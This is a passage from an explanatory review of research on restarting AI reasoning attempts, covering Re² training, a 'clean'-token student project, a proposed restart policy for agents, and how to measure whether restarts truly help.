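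Other researchers have reported their failures too. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), an agent refuted another well-known conjecture in seven of eight independent trials. In the eighth, it produced an incomplete argument and didn't present it as finished. In *OEIS Open* (2026), models tried to prove or disprove 100 open conjectures with a limit of $200 each, and they settled between 29% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 44% (Claude Fable 5). Readers can judge the models' abilities more fairly from these figures, but can't use them to compare ways of restarting.

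For *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026), mathematicians used OpenAI's prompt as a template but ran five or six agents at a time instead of 64. They found the models' output correct in almost all cases but badly organised, and they sometimes had to finish an argument themselves. They also think that newer models make it increasingly unnecessary to ask explicitly for several agents. Their experience suggests that the method can be useful at a smaller scale, but they did not compare it with a plain prompt either.

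### Teaching a model when to start over

The third option is to train the model to make the decision. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad drafts, but it also learned to disregard good ones. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by rewarding a restart only as much as it was worth.

They first measured how much a bad opening matters. Using two small models, they generated 128 answers to each problem in a set of competition problems and found that longer answers to the same problem were less often right. They then took wrong answers, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and let the model continue from there. The more of a wrong answer they kept, the further the model's accuracy fell below that of a fresh attempt. For most of the wrong answers, keeping just the first 20% already caused a significant drop.

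This comparison, which Chen and colleagues' study of thinking traps lacked, supports starting over when the opening is bad, at least for small models. But the researchers knew which answers had turned out wrong, and the model has to decide whether to start over without that knowledge.

In Re², the model can end an attempt by giving a final answer or by choosing to solve the problem again. If it chooses to try again, the surrounding program discards the attempt and gives the model the original problem. During training, the model wrote eight attempts at each problem. The researchers cut each attempt at a random point in its first 80% and generated eight continuations from each cut.

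A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The reward for starting over was the estimated chance that a new attempt would eventually succeed:

reward = c · (1 − sᴿ) / (1 − s).

Here c is the share of right answers among continuations of the other attempts at the same problem, s is the share that chose to start over, and R is the maximum number of restarts, which was five. The formula adds the chance of success on the first new attempt (c), the chance of restarting once more and succeeding on the second (c · s), and so on.

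Suppose 30% of the other continuations are right, 50% are wrong and 20% start over. Then the reward for starting over is 0.3 × (1 − 0.2⁵) / 0.8, or about 0.375. At any point in an attempt, the model should finish if its chance of being right is above 37.5% and start over if it is below. This is the basic rule of restart theory, except that it compares chances of success instead of expected times.

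Training then makes a continuation more likely if it earned more than the average continuation of the same opening. Suppose that after a bad opening, one continuation is right, five are wrong and two start over. The average reward is 0.22, so starting over, which earns 0.375, becomes more likely. Suppose instead that after a good opening, six continuations are right, one is wrong and one starts over. The average is then 0.80, so starting over becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn to drop bad openings without dropping good ones.

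Wang, Xu and colleagues compared this with DAPO, an ordinary form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Average of five tests, DAPO | Average of five tests, Re² | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, Re² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.8 | 32.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
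| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 41.7 | 47.5 | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 47.4 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.9 | 60.5 | 26.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 47.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 | 23.4 |

Re² did better in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and test. After training, models chose to start over in more than 30% of attempts, up from 0.5%.

However, the table favours Re² because its models could try again until they gave an answer, which took more computation. In a fairer comparison, the researchers gave both methods the same number of attempts, counted a decision to start over as an attempt, and took a majority vote. Re² then won consistently only with more than 64 attempts. With few attempts, it could do worse because many attempts on hard problems ended without an answer. This happens because the reward does not penalize the computation that a restart uses.

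It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from better reasoning and how much from withholding bad answers. During training, the share of wrong answers fell a lot while the share of right ones rose slowly. On problems that the DAPO model solved 51.2% of the time, the Re² model scored 81.7%. A filter could raise the DAPO model to the same score by rejecting about three quarters of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, with a new attempt after each rejection. The study didn't test such a filter, so it can't show whether learning to restart is better than checking answers afterwards. On problems that the original model never solved, neither kind of training helped, and the Re² model almost always started over.

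### An early attempt with a "clean" token

A Stanford student project, El, Erol and Park-Kaufmann's *Reinforcement Learning Training for Dynamic Context Management in Mathematical Reasoning*, had tried a simpler version of this idea. It taught a model with half a billion parameters to write a special "clean" token when its search was going badly. A program then deleted the attempt and posed the problem again. The model could restart only once per problem.

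The task was the number game Countdown. The students first trained the model on worked examples from a stronger model. When an example ended in a wrong answer, they replaced that answer with a remark that the search had become confusing, followed by the clean token. They then used reinforcement learning, with the reward based on the model's final answer.

El and colleagues' headline result is a rise from 13.61% to 36.94% on hard problems, but the lower score comes from a model that had no reinforcement learning. A model with the same training but no clean token scored 17.50%, so the token accounts for at most 19 points. The test set had 200 problems, and the reported scores are possible only if 36 of them were hard, so the gain is about seven problems. On the project's final test, the two models solved 49.8% and 49.3%, and the one with the clean token wrote 59% more text. The project showed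 that even a tiny model can learn to request a restart, but it gave little evidence that doing so improves the model's results.

### A policy for an agent

The policy below combines these methods with the findings on triggers, hand-off notes and time limits. It suits tasks with checkable answers, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem.

| Part | Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | End the attempt when the agent reports that it can't answer, when a long passage keeps repeating, or when the same action has given the same result five times. If the agent gives an answer with low confidence, save it and start a second attempt. | Experiment for the first sign, from Lu and colleagues' resets. The other thresholds are judgement. |
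| Cut point | If a check identifies the first wrong step, cut just before it. Otherwise, clear the whole conversation. Restore the files to the last version that passed its tests. | Experiments on small models, for cutting before the mistake and for leaving a bad opening. Restoring the files is judgement. |
| Hand-off | Copy the original request. Add checked results with a way to repeat each check, and a narrow description of any failure that would be costly to repeat. Leave out the old theory. Store the full log outside the context. | Experiments for restating the whole task and omitting wrong ideas. They didn't test a complete note. |
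| Change of approach | Let the first restart tackle the problem as stated. Give each later one a different starting point, and use one to attack the claim if it could be false. Reopen a failed approach only for a new mechanism. | Arithmetic: each failure makes another identical try less promising. The last rule comes from OpenAI's prompt, without a comparison run. |
| Budget | Record how long successful attempts at similar tasks take. Allow each attempt twice the time within which nine in ten of them finished, and make at most ten attempts. | Theory and experiment, for preferring a generous limit to one that is too short. The exact numbers are judgement. |
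| Stopping rule | Stop when an answer passes an independent check, when the budget runs out, or when three different approaches fail at the same obstacle. Then report the strongest checked result and the exact gap. | Arithmetic for the need for a good check. The rest is judgement. |

The harness should enforce the budget and the stopping rule, because a model stuck on a bad idea may keep trying it. For example, if nine in ten successful bug fixes take under 30 minutes, each attempt gets an hour and the whole task gets at most ten hours. The model can propose a restart before an attempt's time runs out, and the user should get the final report.

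When tests can't check the result, a reviewer in a new session can read the task and the answer without the reasoning behind it. This is a reasonable precaution, although Song found little benefit from it in an experiment. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so only faults that affect correctness or the stated requirements should trigger another attempt.

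Engineers should also be ready to remove rules. When the Anthropic engineer first cut back the software harness all at once, its performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With a strong current model, the first candidates for removal are resets on a fixed schedule, since Anthropic found it could drop those.

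## Measuring whether a restart helped

Some failed tasks will succeed on a second try even if nothing changes, so the number of tasks a restart rule rescues can't show whether the rule is worth keeping. Suppose an agent solves each problem in a set 30% of the time. If an engineer retries the problems from 100 failed runs without changing anything, about 30 of the new runs will succeed, though the number could easily be 21 or 39 by chance. If the engineer had also introduced a new prompt or a hand-off note, it would have got the credit for those successes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, in which a result picked for being bad tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

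The example is close to a real case. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini attempt 75 bugs from open-source Python projects six times each. Of 449 usable attempts, 181 failed. When the model got only its original prompt again, it fixed the bug in 54 of those 181 cases (29.8%). The larger GPT-5.4 fixed 43.5% of its own 85 failures the same way. To show that it helps, a restart method has to fix more failures than this plain retry does.

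The overall success rate can't replace this baseline, because retries follow failures, and most failures come from hard bugs. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 60% of its first attempts but only 30% of its retries for this reason. Someone comparing the two rates would wrongly conclude that retrying does harm.

### Three ways to go on

A fair test starts from one stopped attempt, copies its context and files, and goes on in three ways.

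| What happens next | What the model gets | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The old attempt continues | The whole trajectory | The baseline for any restart |
| An independent new attempt | The original problem and files | Against continuing: the effect of removing the trajectory |
| A restart with a hand-off note | The original problem and files, plus the note | Against a new attempt: the effect of the note |

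All three should get the same amount of further computation, and the third's share should include the computation used to write the note. Because outcomes are random, each needs several runs per problem.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared continuing a run with starting afresh on software tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They rebuilt the exact state of failed runs after chosen steps and let the agent continue from there many times to estimate its chance of success. In each of 30 runs, they found a point where a fresh start with the remaining steps seemed better by at least ten percentage points, and they made eight real fresh starts for each point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because this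 selection favoured points where the estimate for continuing was low by chance, and they remeasured only the fresh starts.

A restart could not matter on most tasks, because in eight ordinary runs per task, the agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks every time and 28 never. Shen and colleagues drew their failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times. They calculated that restarting at the right points would raise success on such tasks from 44% to 57%, a gain of about two percentage points across all 150 tasks.

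Ye and colleagues compared plain retries with retries that included either the transcript of the failed attempt or a lesson the model had written from it. The transcript raised the success rate from 29.8% to 39.2% and the lesson raised it to 37.2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The lesson was the least cost-effective, since at the study's prices a dollar bought about 12 fixes with it, compared with 14 with plain retries and 16 with the transcript.

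Their study also shows how easily a gain can shrink. After 46 tasks, attempts with the transcript led plain retries by 18.6 points, and the result looked highly significant. On the other 29 tasks they did 5.9 points worse, which cut the overall lead to 9.4 points. Among the successful repairs, 11 of 71 made with the transcript failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 from plain retries. Counting only repairs that also passed these tests, the lead was 5.0 points. Ye and colleagues had 52 bugs that produced failures, and they estimate that reliably detecting a seven-point gain would take roughly 106 to 210.

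*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested continuing, restarting with notes, and rewinding, a truncation method that restores both the context and the files to an earlier point. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 solved 78.7% by continuing, 70.8% by restarting with notes and 83.1% by rewinding. So a full restart can be worse than continuing when it throws away finished work. But the researchers set no limit on tokens and stopped a run only when it failed the same check five times in a row, so the methods used different amounts of computation. In one task, the restarting agent still failed after 26 new attempts.

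They also tried both continuing and rewinding each of 50 stuck runs. Continuing rescued 8% of them, and rewinding rescued 30%. Regression to the mean can't explain that gap, because both methods began from the same failures.

### How a false gain arises

- Extra computation enters when the restarted run gets a new budget on top of what the first run used. It may succeed only because the agent worked for longer.
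- Choosing the best of several answers turns one restart into many, each with its own chance of success.
- A verifier that knows the answer can restart only the wrong attempts, which no real user could do on an unsolved problem. It also gives the model information. As *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) notes, telling a model that its last answer was wrong narrows the choices, and on a yes-or-no question it gives the answer away.
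- Testing only cases already known to have failed brings in regression to the mean, and it hides any harm to attempts that were going well.

Removing cases after the runs have finished also distorts the comparison. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared resuming with restarting after an early wrong step that the software had accepted without reporting an error. It excluded the cases in which the agent corrected itself, and in those that remained, resuming succeeded in 3 of 13 and restarting in 12 of 13. The exclusion left different cases in each group, so the gap between these results doesn't measure the effect of restarting alone. The same paper's comparisons after visible tool failures avoid this problem, and restarting still did better. With gpt-oss, for example, restarting completed 43 of 48 goals correctly and resuming completed 29.

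### Counting the harm

Regression to the mean also affects successful attempts. If an agent reruns 100 successful attempts at problems it solves 30% of the time, about 70 of the new attempts will fail. A false alarm, which restarts a run that would have succeeded, can therefore turn a success into a failure. Researchers can measure how often this happens by also letting the original run finish.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small monitor to predict failure from an agent's recent steps. They tested it on 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software tasks. At its most sensitive setting, their percentages work out to 194 alarms, 114 on runs that would have failed and 80 on runs that would have succeeded.

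| Response to an alarm | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Good runs lost, of 80 | Success over all 500 runs | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the run finish | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Start again from nothing | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18% |
| Start again with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 44% |

A study that retried only the failures would have reported 23 rescues for the plain restart. The true gain was one run in 500. In general, a restart rule raises the success rate only if

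(1 − s) · r > s · h,

where s is the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded, r is the share of failing runs that the restart rescues, and h is the share of good runs that it loses. Here the two sides are 0.119 and 0.113.

Restarts that kept the old edits did much better, but the edits don't account for all of the difference. After the alarm, the harness let the old run continue until the agent had gone five steps without changing anything, so some good runs probably finished their repair in that time. When the harness stopped the run immediately, restarts that kept the edits lost 15 of the 80 good runs instead of 7. They also used more tokens than plain restarts, which could have used the difference for more tries.

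Using a stronger model to detect mistakes doesn't necessarily make restarts less harmful. Shen and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to read complete runs and mark the first mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The researchers calculated that restarting wherever the model marked a mistake would lower the success rate by 4 percentage points with Sol and 7 with Astra.

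Harm of this kind also occurs in robotics. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robot sometimes backed away and tried again. On one task, the share of episodes this spoiled was 12.6 percentage points higher than with a placebo (95% interval 0.8 to 24.2). In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), retries after detailed feedback corrected 181 of 372 wrong answers and spoiled 18 of 505 right ones. That is a good ratio, but the experiment had no retries without feedback, so some of the 181 might have been corrected on a second try anyway.

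### Letting go of a wrong answer without finding the right one

A restart can remove a wrong idea without leading to a solution. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured these two effects separately with rebus puzzles, in which pictures, letters and their positions stand for a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E give "M-A-in-E", or Maine.

The researchers collected 400 puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. In each model's reasoning, they looked for the first point where the model identified a clue that didn't fit the answer it had settled on. Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max then continued from that point under four conditions, with or without their earlier reasoning and with either one continuation or three independent ones. When there were three, a new session of the same model picked the final answer from them.

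A model whose earlier reasoning was removed still had the puzzle and a standard statement of the evidence and the conflict, so this condition was a restart with a short hand-off note, not an independent new attempt. The table gives the results for a single continuation.

| Outcome | Qwen 3.7 Plus, history kept | History removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, history kept | History removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
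| Stayed with its wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Corrected its wrong answer | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Went wrong after having the right answer | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the history reduced how often the two models kept a wrong answer by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. They corrected wrong answers only slightly more often, and neither increase was significant (p = .125 and .625). Most of the wrong answers they abandoned were replaced with other wrong answers. The models also made more errors on puzzles they had already answered correctly, though these groups were small. Over all 157 cases, they ended with 59 right answers with their history and 58 without it.

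This result is strong evidence that the restart reduced fixation, but weak evidence that it helped the model solve problems. The restart would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had measured only whether the model dropped its old answer. Had they tested only answers that were initially wrong, they would have counted the seven extra repairs and missed the eight extra errors.

Qwen 3.7 Plus found more right answers when it made three continuations instead of one, but it didn't always select them. Without its history, it produced the right answer at least once for 16 of the 60 puzzles and selected it for 10 of them. With its history, it produced the right answer at least once for 8 puzzles and selected it for 7. Qwen 3.8 Max found the right answer for 9 of 44 puzzles with or without its history, and selected it every time. Three continuations used about 3.6 to 4.7 times as many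 tokens as one, so a comparison with a single continuation isn't compute-matched.

### A reset with and without new evidence

There may have been few repairs partly because removing the history gave the models no new information. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, varied the information separately from the reset. They used diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blank positions over several rounds, not strictly from left to right. A researcher can blank out any part of an unfinished response and have the model fill it in again.

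Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 150 multiple-choice questions that required combining facts. At step 20 of 32, after each model had written some of its reasoning, the researchers gave it a correct passage of evidence, a passage altered to support a wrong answer, or a message that no evidence was available. At step 24, they blanked out nothing, only the answer, or both the reasoning and the answer.

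| What the model had to write again | Correct with true evidence | With false evidence | With no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| The answer | 55.6% | 37.1% | 42.0% |
| The reasoning and the answer | 96.7% | 8.7% | 33.6% |

When the model had true evidence, resetting its reasoning path raised accuracy by 41 points over resetting only its answer. Without evidence, resetting the path lowered accuracy by 8 points. The reset helped by removing old reasoning that had kept the model from using the evidence. With no new evidence to use, the model only guessed again at the same question and lost whatever was sound in its first guess.

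The reset also made false evidence more likely to mislead the models. After a path reset, they gave the planted wrong answer 90% of the time. A clean context can therefore make a mistaken hand-off note more harmful, since no earlier reasoning remains to contradict it.

The effect isn't universal. In a second test with 100 questions and no answer choices, resetting the path instead of the answer raised accuracy from 8% to 54% for one model and from 4% to 67% for another, but only from 65% to 66% for the third. All three are also small models of an unusual kind. For ordinary language models, it is useful to test a restart both with and without the new information, because a combined test can't separate the effect of the restart from the effect of the information.

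### Whether stronger models gain less

Wrong drafts reduced accuracy more in smaller models, and cutting off the reasoning before a thinking trap helped an 8-billion-parameter model but not a 120-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that restarts matter less as models improve, but the newer comparisons are less consistent.

A stronger model is more likely to succeed in a new attempt, but also more likely to rescue the old one. In Shen and colleagues' calculation, restarting at the chosen moments added 13 points for Qwen3.6-27B but only 5 for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, because an agent that usually fails gains little from a fresh start. In Wang, Lyu and colleagues' test, the plain restart helped the weaker model more, adding 1.6 points for the 9B model and 0.2 for the 27B one, because the stronger agent had more good runs that a restart could throw away.

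Strong models can still gain a lot if the restart preserves their work. On Zhuang and colleagues' own set of 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the harness rewound the context without restoring the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for continuing without rewinding. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and these studies did not run the three-way comparison on GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. The nearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that splitting a long run into short ones helped newer models less.

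### The same problems in studies of people

In experiments on breaks, extra working time can similarly look like an effect of the break, as it may have in Henok and colleagues' first necklace experiment.

Dropout can make a break seem to help when it has no effect. Suppose 60 people fail a puzzle, and 15 of them would solve it on a second try with or without a break. If all 60 try again immediately, 25% succeed. If they take a week off instead and 20 of those who would have failed again don't return, 15 of the remaining 40 succeed, or 37.5%. Researchers can avoid this error by including the dropouts when they calculate the success rate.

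Selecting people because they failed also produces regression to the mean. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), people who scored below 80% on a quiz about a privacy policy reviewed the material and took the quiz again. Average scores rose by 0.13 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The review may well have helped, but some people had probably scored low through bad luck and would have improved anyway. Measuring the effect of the review would require a group of low scorers who retook the quiz without reviewing the material.
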